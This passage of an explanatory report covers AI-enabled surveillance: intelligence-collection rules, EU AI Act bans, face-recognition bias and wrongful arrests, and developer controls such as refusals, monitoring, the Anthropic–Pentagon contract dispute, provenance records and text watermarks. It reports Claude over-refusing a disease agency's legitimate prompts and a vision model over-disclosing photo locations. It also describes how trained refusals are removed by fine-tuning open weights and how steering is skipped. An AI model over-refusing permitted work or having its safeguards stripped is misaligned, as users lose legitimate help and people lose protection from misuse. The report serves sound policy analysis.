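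Even a permanent lapse would not affect a larger source of data. Executive Order 12333, a presidential order rather than a law passed by Congress, allows agencies to collect communications in bulk overseas without naming a target and without court supervision. Under one such programme, the National Security Agency recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days.

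Rules limit what agencies may do with Americans' messages that they collect incidentally, but the rules were written on the assumption that people do the reading. Just Security gives the example of a rule that agencies normally delete unreviewed material about Americans after five years, unless a senior official confirms in writing that it has intelligence value. A model could draft these justifications in bulk. If it produced 10,000 a day, an official reviewing them for eight hours straight would have less than three seconds for each.

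Intelligence reports also replace Americans' names with labels such as "USP1", and an analyst who wants the name has to file a request, which leaves a record. A model that can identify a pseudonymous writer from scattered details could sometimes work out the name without a request. Special restrictions apply when an analyst searches for a particular American by name or email address, but a search by meaning can find the same person without anyone typing an identifier.

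All three arguments are about what could happen. The government hasn't disclosed whether agencies use models in these ways, and if the court that oversees Section 702 has ruled on it, the ruling is still secret. The retention problem seems the easiest to fix, because Congress could limit how many justifications an official may sign. The problem with names is harder, because a model's output may include a name even when the question was about something else.

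### The European Union's bans

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach and prohibits certain uses of AI outright, whoever collected the data. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans most relevant to watching people in public or online include these three:

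| Banned use | Main exceptions and limits |
|---|---|
| Building or expanding face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or security cameras | No exception for police, but the ban doesn't cover a targeted search for pictures of one person |
| Using biometric data, such as a face, to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, and some sorting of such data by police |
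| Real-time biometric identification by police in public places | Searches for certain victims and missing people, serious and imminent threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes |

The exceptions to the third ban resemble the uses that police and vendors emphasise. Officers may search for missing people, for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. They may also act on a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. A court or an independent authority must approve the search beforehand, or within 24 hours in an emergency. The country must also first have passed a law that permits such searches.

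The Act allows identification from recordings under its rules for high-risk systems, which were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these rules until as late as December 2027. The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't have restricted a European intelligence service that did what Israel reportedly did in Tehran.

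These bans fit older, specialised software better than general-purpose models. Biometric identification means comparing someone's face, walk or other bodily features with a database to establish who they are. A search for a man in a red coat isn't biometric identification, even if it follows him across a city. A model that infers someone's politics from their posts or from a slogan on their T-shirt uses no biometric data. A search that mentions race, like some of those in the Flock data, is a harder case because the software may judge race from a face. Even then, the exception for police might apply.

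Other European laws cover part of this gap. Data protection law treats political opinions and religious beliefs as especially sensitive however someone learns them, and police may process such data only where strictly necessary. The AI Act also bans predicting, solely from a person's profile or personality traits, that they will commit a crime, which could rule out some automated searches for suspects. But it allows software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Police could therefore ask a model to find everyone who ran from a particular robbery, but would have a much harder time justifying a request to find everyone who looks likely to commit a robbery.

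## Who is harmed by errors and bias, and which safeguards help?

In the earlier example of software that looks for 100 wanted people among a million passers-by, a false positive rate of 1% made almost every flag wrong. Cutting that rate to 0.1% helps, but with 90% recall the software still flags about 1,000 people wrongly and only 90 correctly, so its precision is about 8%.

Suppose the false positive rate is 0.3% for a fifth of the population and still 0.1% for everyone else. The 200,000 people in the first group receive 600 false flags, and the other 800,000 receive 800. A fifth of the population receives 43% of the false flags. A vendor could truthfully advertise an overall rate of 0.14% without mentioning this disparity.

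A much lower error rate can solve this problem. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live face recognition cameras in 2024–25 were correct. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, which implies that the cameras scanned about 3.3 million faces. At a rate of 0.1%, they would have raised about 3,300 false alerts, and 38% of all alerts would have been correct instead of more than 99%. But ten false alerts are too few to show whether some groups are disproportionately affected.

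### Differences in face matching

The best measurements of bias in surveillance come from face matching, which police mostly do with dedicated software rather than general-purpose models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* traces concern about this bias back more than 30 years. *Gender Shades*, an influential 2018 study, tested a related task, identifying a person's sex from their face, and found much worse results for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that most face recognition algorithms were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others.

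NIST still runs these tests. Its *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches depend heavily on photo quality, so a camera that underexposes dark skin can cause them. False matches are more common in some groups even when the photos are good, because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from those groups. This can happen when the training data underrepresents those groups.

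Among the ten best algorithms in March 2025, the false positive rate for West Africans averaged about 23 times the rate for Eastern Europeans, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The rate for women was 4.6 times the rate for men. The best algorithm wrongly matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

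The most extreme ratios are unreliable because they compare small groups. NIST also uses country of origin as a substitute for race, and a photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. The chief scientist of one face recognition company estimated that error rates in practice differ between racial groups by a factor of about 1.5. The company has an interest in a low figure, but even a difference of that size would shift many errors onto one group.

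Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested two facial recognition products using photographs and video of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, and about 180,000 police custody photographs. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the software that police use to search the Police National Database for a suspect's face. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers software for street cameras. Both products give each pair of faces a similarity score and report a match when the score passes a threshold. The table shows how often they reported a match for someone who wasn't in the custody photographs.

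| Group | Database search, threshold 0.8 | Live cameras, threshold 50 | Live cameras, threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Black | 5.5% | 1.71% | 0.54% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 0.59% | 0.20% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 2.67% | 0.83% |

The two products score similarity on different scales, so their thresholds aren't comparable. The last two rows show why an audit should report results for combinations of groups. In the database search, the rate was 5.5% for all Black volunteers, but almost 10% for Black women and less than 0.5% for Black men.

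Who is harmed by a false match also depends on the system. A live camera can lead police to stop a passer-by whose face was wrongly matched. In a database search, the person in the submitted picture is still unknown, and the harm falls on someone in the database who looks similar.

The laboratory judged the live software equitable at threshold 55 because the differences there weren't statistically significant. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, since it rests on only seven false alerts involving three people, two of them Black and one Asian. A real difference could easily go undetected in such a small sample. At threshold 50, with 21 false alerts, the difference was significant. With a watchlist of 18,000 people, closer to the size police might use, the laboratory expected false alerts for about one in 375 Black women. Police guidance suggests keeping the rate below one in 1,000.

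### Bias in language models

A language model can treat people differently because of how they write. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models text in African American English and in standard American English, then asked about the writers. The models matched users of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they were also more likely to convict these writers and sentence them to death. Training on human feedback had made the models less likely to express openly racist views but hadn't removed their dialect bias.

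Those models are now old, and judging an imaginary defendant is a different task from flagging a threatening post. But the study does suggest how to test a model that moderates posts or searches for threats. An agency could write the same harmless messages in several dialects and compare how often the model flags each version. It would also need to test the model on real posts, since people who speak different dialects may write about different things.

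According to Just Security, people who are wrongly flagged can lose an immigration benefit, face extra questioning at the border, get a visit from the police, or be placed on a watchlist, a placement that is almost impossible to challenge.

### Wrongful arrests

Most documented cases of serious harm involve face recognition. In June 2026, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reported that 15 people were known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false match. The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine as of March, most of them Black. Lawyers in the same Florida case put the figure at more than two dozen since 2019, according to News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026).

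Whichever count is right, we can't calculate an error rate from it. New York police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in the first five years they used it, and nobody knows how many were mistaken. Someone who never learns that software picked them out can't report the error, and an innocent person who accepts a plea deal may never be counted.

Known cases show how a false match becomes an arrest. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in custody over an assault he didn't commit. The software had matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly covered face, and police then steered the victim towards identifying him. A Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been, and lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills. Her lawsuit alleges that police treated the match alone as sufficient grounds for arrest,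 according to McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

In the Florida case, police accused Robert Dillon of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles away. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, the warrant application left out that the suspect was a regular customer, that Dillon lived five hours away, and that a search of number-plate records had not found his car near the restaurant.

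Police described the result as a 93% match. That similarity score doesn't necessarily mean there was a 93% chance that Dillon was the suspect. If, for example, one stranger in 100,000 would score as high as Dillon did, a search of a million photographs would return about ten innocent people with that score, and the real suspect might not be in the database.

### Better software and stricter thresholds

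Developers can reduce some of these differences with better training data. After *Gender Shades*, Microsoft quickly improved its software's results for Black women by balancing its data. Algorithms developed in East Asia have tended to do better on East Asian faces than Western algorithms, probably because of their training data.

Equal numbers of photographs of each group don't guarantee equal accuracy. One dataset had the same number of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but researchers later found that the Indian and Asian faces were consistently larger in the frame. In some experiments, balanced data still gave unequal results, and less balanced data gave fairer ones. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of leading companies' software in NIST's tests. Some companies cut the ratio of error rates between groups within two or three years, but at others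 the ratio stayed the same or grew.

The UK's replacement for its database software shows how a better algorithm can reduce errors. Using the same volunteers' photographs, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a range of thresholds at which the new software made no errors for any group. Even when the laboratory lowered the threshold until 5% of searches gave a false match, the only significant differences were between age groups. But at a very strict threshold, the software missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men.

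These results came from clear photographs of cooperative people. Security camera images are often blurred, dark or taken from above, and no threshold is likely to eliminate errors on those. The old software's maker told Biometric Update that later versions had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*), so police might have avoided some of it by updating.

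Raising the threshold is quicker than replacing the software. At a threshold of 0.9, the old system made no false matches in the laboratory's test and still found 91.9% of the people it should have found, although it found 98% of Asian volunteers and only 87% of Black ones. Eliminating false matches is still a large improvement for someone who fears a wrongful arrest.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased and ordered a higher match threshold to reduce the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month.

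Without knowing how many of the lost matches were correct, it is hard to judge how much the higher threshold would have hindered investigations. It probably removed many correct matches, because a poor picture produces a lower score even for the right person. It also removed false matches, which take up police time and could lead officers to question someone innocent. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people they had questioned by mistake.

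The episode also shows the limits of keeping an audit private. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Publishing results by group lets regulators and defence lawyers question how police use an algorithm, though it doesn't correct the algorithm. In the United States, companies choose whether to enter NIST's tests, so a government buyer would have to make participation a condition of purchase to be sure of seeing the results.

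### Why human review often fails

Police and vendors often answer concerns about errors by saying that a person checks every match. In the example with a false positive rate of 0.1% for everyone, suppose a reviewer keeps all 90 correct flags and rejects 90% of the wrong ones. About 100 wrong flags remain, and precision rises from 8% to 47%. If the reviewer rejects only half of the wrong ones, precision rises to 15%.

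The lower figure may be closer to what happens with faces, because the software tends to confuse people who look alike or appear in poor pictures, and human reviewers find those cases hard too. The Federation of American Scientists cites studies in which people missed many of the software's errors, and some in which adding a less accurate human judgement made the combined result worse. People are also better at recognising faces of their own race, so a reviewer may repeat the software's bias instead of correcting it.

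A witness can repeat the software's mistake. In New York, software flagged Trevis Williams as a possible match for a suspect, and the victim then picked him out of a photo line-up, even though he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described. The software had selected Williams because his face resembled the suspect's, which also made the victim more likely to choose him, so her choice was not independent confirmation. An alibi, a phone record or a height measurement is better evidence because it doesn't depend on that resemblance.

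Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output, further weakens human review. The drugstore chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters between 2012 and 2020. False alerts led staff to follow, confront and search customers, including an 11-year-old girl. The US Federal Trade Commission found that the company hadn't taught staff how to interpret alerts or warned them that the alerts could be wrong. The commission barred Rite Aid from using the technology in its stores for five years.

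Training can't remove every reason to defer to the software. Just Security points out that an intelligence analyst may expect more blame for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one. An agency that wants analysts to really review the software's flags would have to protect those who dismiss a flag for good reasons, and check a sample of both dismissed and accepted flags.

Rules can require more than a second look. New York police must send pictures to a specialist unit that can reject poor ones, and Detroit police need evidence beyond a software match before they put someone in a line-up. Detroit's rule deals directly with the problem in the Williams case. But many departments, including New York's, already have a rule that a match is only a lead, and officers don't always follow it. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey,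 2026) blames wrongful arrests in Jacksonville on police who treated possible matches as grounds for arrest.

### The right to contest a match

A court can give such a rule some force. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested over a fraudulent check. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The police department's policy said that a face recognition match couldn't establish identity. The ruling denies the detective automatic protection from the lawsuit at this stage, without deciding whether he is liable. The risk of being sued gives other officers a personal reason to look for more evidence.

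Osorio could contest the match because he could prove he wasn't at the bank. Many people can't show where they were on an ordinary afternoon months earlier, and a defendant may not know that software was involved. Maryland therefore requires that defence lawyers be told when police used face recognition. Even then, the remedy comes late, as it did for Gatlin, who took two years to clear his name.

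Contesting a result is even harder when there is no arrest. A person on a secret watchlist may notice only that border officers keep stopping them, and an alibi can't disprove a model's assessment of their posts. They need safeguards that take effect earlier, such as requiring an agency to have evidence before it adds a name and to delete the name if nobody renews the evidence.

### Accurate surveillance can still be unjust

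Some critics think the debate about errors distracts from a larger problem. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has long argued that face recognition is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not" (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). If a government uses cameras to list everyone at a peaceful protest, more accurate software helps it punish more of them.

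Equal error rates aren't enough, even for people who worry only about mistakes. In the earlier example, a developer could equalize the rates by raising everyone else's false positive rate to 0.3%. The disadvantaged group would still receive 600 false flags, while everyone else's would triple from 800 to 2,400. Equal rates also don't produce equal burdens if the cameras are mostly in certain neighbourhoods. Rite Aid installed its system mainly in areas with disproportionately non-white populations, so residents there would have faced more false alerts even from unbiased software.

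Greater accuracy can also encourage wider use. If a new version halves the false positive rate but police scan four times as many faces, the number of false flags doubles.

Police forces and shops already use face recognition, and its error rates affect people for as long as they do. A ban that passes in five years won't help someone who is in jail now because of a false match. People who want a ban can also demand stricter thresholds and independent evidence in the meantime, and an audit that finds serious bias may strengthen their case. But an audit that finds a system treats every group alike at a particular threshold wouldn't show that police in England and Wales were right to scan 4.6 million faces in 2024.

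## Can developers refuse harmful uses and keep the useful ones?

Audits and stricter thresholds apply once somebody has decided to use a system. A model's developer can act earlier by limiting what the model does and who may use it. The developer can write rules for users, train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, offer some models only to selected customers, and put limits in contracts.

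### Rules and refusals

A usage policy lists what users agree not to do. It gives the company grounds to close an account, but it doesn't prevent misuse by itself. Users of Anthropic's model Claude, for example, agree not to use it for certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

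Developers can set different rules for different customers. In January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analyzing foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it still "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

Developers also train models to decline certain requests, but these refusals sometimes block legitimate users. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The court's order doesn't describe the prompts, but a disease agency has good reason to ask questions that would look alarming from an anonymous user. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the agency's access to suit its work.

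### Plain requests to ChatGPT

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) examined how often ChatGPT helps when it perhaps shouldn't. Between March and May 2026, Hussain submitted 55 plainly worded requests through ChatGPT's public website, covering seven kinds of task, including planning camera networks, profiling individuals, writing surveillance software, and disinformation and censorship. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests (60%).

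The rate was 85.7% for surveillance infrastructure and 36.4% for disinformation. Those percentages correspond to about six of seven requests and four of 11, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If it is real, one reason may be that people who request disinformation often reveal their purpose by asking for something false, while a request for a camera network looks much the same whether it comes from an airport or a secret police force.

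Hussain reviewed every answer by hand. A simple count of refusals would miss any answer that opens with a refusal but then gives detailed instructions.

The 60% figure shows that someone who simply asks ChatGPT for help spying on others will often get it, but it isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps such people. The study covered only that product and counted one run of each plain request, although a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time. The requests also weren't meant to represent what users ask, and Hussain argues that no list could, because the number of possible surveillance requests is unlimited.

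Some of the 55 requests could have been ordinary technical tasks, such as building a face recognition system that uses several cameras, so a helpful answer is not always a failure. A model that refused all 55 would get a perfect score on this list but be useless to a security engineer. To find out whether a model refuses the right requests, researchers would need to pair each harmful request with a legitimate one in similar words, then count how often the model answers the harmful ones and refuses the legitimate ones.

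### How precisely to answer

*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did count both kinds for questions about where someone took a photograph. Location suits this well because a model can give a partial answer, such as the city without the street.

People had labelled each test photograph with how precisely an answer should give its location: no more precisely than a continent or other area larger than a country, the country or city, or the exact place. A picture of a private home might call for a vague answer and a picture of a famous landmark for an exact one. An answer over-discloses if it is more precise than the label allows, and under-discloses if it is vaguer. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model.

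| Version of the model | Right level | Over-disclosure | Under-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47.3% | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| With a written privacy policy in its instructions | 48.8% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Steered | 58.5% | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 64.2% | 13.2% | 22.6% |

Fine-tuning trains the model further, here on examples of suitable answers. Steering changes the model's internal calculations while it answers, without changing its parameters. At each step, the model holds its intermediate results as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged these lists over the photographs at each level and found that the three averages lay roughly in order along a line. A new photograph's position along that line gives an estimate of how much detail is appropriate.

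If the estimate calls for a vague answer, the software changes the list to

h + α × (m₁ − m₂)

where *m₁* is the average list for vague answers, *m₂* is the average for answers at the middle level, and α sets the strength of the push. It does the reverse for photographs that call for an exact answer, and leaves the model alone when the estimate falls in the middle.

A simple formula applied to the model's internal numbers before it answered picked the right level for 57.6% of the photographs, while the unmodified model answered at the right level for only 47.3%. Some of the information needed for a more discreet answer was therefore already in the model, although the formula was still wrong for more than 40% of the photographs.

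Fine-tuning cut over-disclosure, where the model answers too precisely, by about 70%, but it made overly vague answers two and a half times as common. Steering reduced over-disclosure less, but it also caused a much smaller increase in vague answers. If every error of the same kind does equal harm, steering is the better choice only when a needlessly vague answer is at least about one and a half times as harmful as an over-precise one. For pictures of people's homes, most people would probably consider the over-precise answer worse, which favours fine-tuning.

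Reducing one error doesn't always increase the other. With Llama-3.2-11B, a larger model, steering lowered over-disclosure from 40.7% to 28.0% and under-disclosure from 20.6% to 17.7%. A written privacy policy cut over-disclosure further, to 23.9%, but raised under-disclosure to 40.7%. The policy seems to have made the model vaguer in general without making it better at telling homes from landmarks.

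The labels depend on what the picture shows, not on who is asking. Someone who is lost outside a friend's house may get an answer too vague to help, while a stalker with a photograph of their target outside a well-known café may get the exact address.

### Watching accounts

A company that hosts a model can also watch how each account uses it. The commercial version of Claude has software that looks for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervenes. This kind of monitoring exposed many of the influence campaigns described earlier.

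A developer can more easily tell propagandists from ordinary heavy users when each sends many requests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software flags 0.1% of a propagandist's requests and 0.01% of an ordinary heavy user's, and each sends 5,000. The propagandist gets five flags on average and the ordinary user gets 0.5. If the flags are independent and the company acts on the third flag, it catches about 88% of propagandists and 1.4% of ordinary users.

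Closing accounts automatically would still be a mistake. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a propagandist, the rule would also catch about 144 ordinary users. A person has to read the conversations before the company bans anyone. An operator who spreads the work over many accounts would collect fewer flags on each.

That review reduces users' privacy, because the company is reading their private conversations. OpenAI learned of the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi because a user asked ChatGPT to polish reports about it. The same access would let a company read a journalist's notes or a patient's questions. Stricter monitoring for misuse therefore means more surveillance of all users, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

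### Choosing the customers

Developers can also restrict a powerful model, or a version with looser rules, to customers they have vetted. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which used its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. The company briefed senior US officials before anyone outside Anthropic could use the model, and later gave government partners access.

Checking customers tells a developer who they are, but less about how they will use the model. The police officers accused of using plate readers to track former partners had legitimate access to the readers. Small newspapers and independent researchers may also struggle to qualify for access that a large agency gets easily.

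### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Contract terms matter most where the developer can't see what the customer is doing. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security work, has software that scores prompts for risk, but the software can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. Anthropic also can't read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

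In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI. A forum post, *When the Court Said Orwellian*, quotes the memorandum as calling for models "free from usage policy constraints".

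Anthropic gave two reasons for keeping the surveillance ban. It argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, such as the large-scale analysis of purchased data, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The experiments by Ko and colleagues provide some independent support for the second reason, since Claude often linked anonymous records to named people when the user had asked only a harmless business question.

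The Pentagon argued that existing law made the limits unnecessary, and it also objected to giving a supplier any say over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception. In the America First Policy Institute statement *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's objection, arguing that a supplier with control over lawful uses creates "operational uncertainty".

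These two objections are in tension. If the limits only repeated the law, they would not restrict the military any further. They become a constraint when the two sides disagree about whether a particular use counts as mass surveillance, and then it matters who decides. The Pentagon can reasonably argue that officials answerable to voters, not a company, should make military decisions, and Anthropic can reasonably argue that it needn't sell a product for a use it considers unsafe.

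Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. Yet on 4 March, after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to agreement.

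Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised such concerns. Because the January memorandum applied to every AI contract, the companies that later signed with the Pentagon presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI said its own agreement banned mass domestic surveillance, and it had also reportedly agreed to a "safety layer" with the Pentagon. Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal.

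### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and the government appealed a week later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allows. That law is about sabotage by an adversary, and the government had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use. Lin added that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

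The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, disagreed and upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. It also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

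Lin's ruling was still in effect after that decision. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear its case, which was ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

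The lawsuits are about how the government may treat a supplier that refuses, not whether it may use AI to watch Americans. But they affect how much a refusal costs. In the California case, Anthropic gave evidence that the measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and a smaller company might not survive a comparable loss. Even a complete victory for Anthropic wouldn't make the Pentagon accept its terms. As long as other developers sell similar models without the ban, the ban limits which model the government uses more than what the government can do.

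### Once the parameters are public

Publishing a model's parameters weakens all of these controls. The developer of an open-weight model can attach a licence that forbids surveillance, but it has no account to close and usually no way to learn of a violation. It can't control who uses the model, because anyone can pass on a copy, and it can't take the model back if a problem emerges.

Trained refusals remain in the published model, but a user can remove them with more training. Costello and colleagues did this to a version of GPT-4o for their experiments on conspiracy theories. Controls applied while a model is answering are even easier to avoid. The location study assumes an attacker who can send pictures and questions but can't reach the model's parameters or internal numbers, but someone who runs Qwen3.5-4B on their own computer can leave out the steering.

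How much protection this removes depends on the task. For mass-produced posts, Musser's estimates suggest that monitoring a hosted model adds little to a propagandist's costs once a good open-weight model is available. Reading posts for signs of a protest doesn't take an especially strong model, and the Chinese monitoring tool described earlier was apparently built around a small open-weight one. For such tasks, a refusal from ChatGPT or Claude is mostly an inconvenience. Controls on hosted models can do more when the task needs a model whose weights nobody has published, but only until an open-weight model catches up.

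Some users have good reasons to want models that no company monitors. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers to search patient records, and a newspaper can do the same with leaked documents, without sending them to a developer whose staff might read them. A developer that gives users this privacy can't also monitor propagandists who download the same model.

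## Do labels, watermarks and detectors limit misleading content?

When a model doesn't refuse a harmful request, its developer can still mark the output so that people can find out it came from AI. Marks and detectors can help identify where content came from, but not whether it is misleading. A real photograph of a flood becomes misleading when someone posts it with the wrong city and year, and an AI-generated diagram of a heart valve can be accurate. Marks and detectors therefore reduce misinformation only if the false content came from AI, someone detects this, and readers believe it less as a result.

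### Signed records in files

Provenance data is signed information attached to a file that records where the file came from and how people edited it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose framework covers capture, processing, delivery and verification, as Wersényi and Koech (2026), in *Content Credentials*, explain. For a generated picture, it works roughly like this:

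1. The image generator writes a short record of which program made the picture.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image.
3. It signs the record and the hash with a private key, and attaches them to the file with a certificate that identifies the company.
4. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, that program adds its own signed record, which refers back to the earlier one.
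5. A platform that receives the file recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and can then show users a label.

Someone would need a company's private key to forge a record in its name, but records are easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that converting a file, re-saving it or taking a screenshot can leave a copy without its record. Nothing in the copy shows that a record ever existed, so a missing record isn't evidence that a picture is genuine.

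Cameras can also sign their pictures, which could help a witness whose video a politician dismisses as a deepfake. YouTube introduced a "captured with a camera" label in 2024. According to PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024), a video qualified only if every tool used, from camera to upload, supported a recent version of the standard and no edit had broken the chain of records. Few witnesses' videos would meet those conditions. Even a valid record shows only how someone made the video, and they may have staged the scene.

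Platforms also ignore records that are still attached when someone uploads a file. In 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms. OpenAI attaches C2PA records to all Sora videos, but only YouTube disclosed that this one was AI-generated, in a notice that was hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*. Sora's videos also carried a visible logo, but services for removing it had already appeared, according to the Post's article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

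Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, has twice tested whether platforms label AI content. In October 2025, it published 516 posts and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label such content. In March 2026, it made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what it posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

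Part of the problem is that companies mark files differently. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. But Meta's image generator used another form of metadata, and Instagram recognised some of its images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. This should be fairly easy to fix. The audit also tested an easy case, because all the files came from companies that had promised to help identify AI content, while a propagandist can choose a generator that attaches no record.

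### How a text watermark works

Copying and pasting text removes any record stored in the file, so a text watermark has to be in the words themselves. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The words "overcast" and "grey" may be equally suitable here, and a model would normally use a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, the choice depends on a secret key and the few preceding words.

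Anthropic's method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text runs a tournament between possible next words, usually with many rounds. A simplified version with one round and two equally likely words shows the principle:

1. The software uses the key and the preceding words to give each possible next word a score of 0 or 1. The scores look random, but anyone with the key can work them out again.
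2. The model draws two candidates at random. Half the time, both are the same word.
3. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random.

When the two candidates are different words, at least one of them has a score of 1 three quarters of the time. When they are the same word, its score is 1 half the time. The average score of the chosen word is therefore

½ × ¾ + ½ × ½ = 0.625

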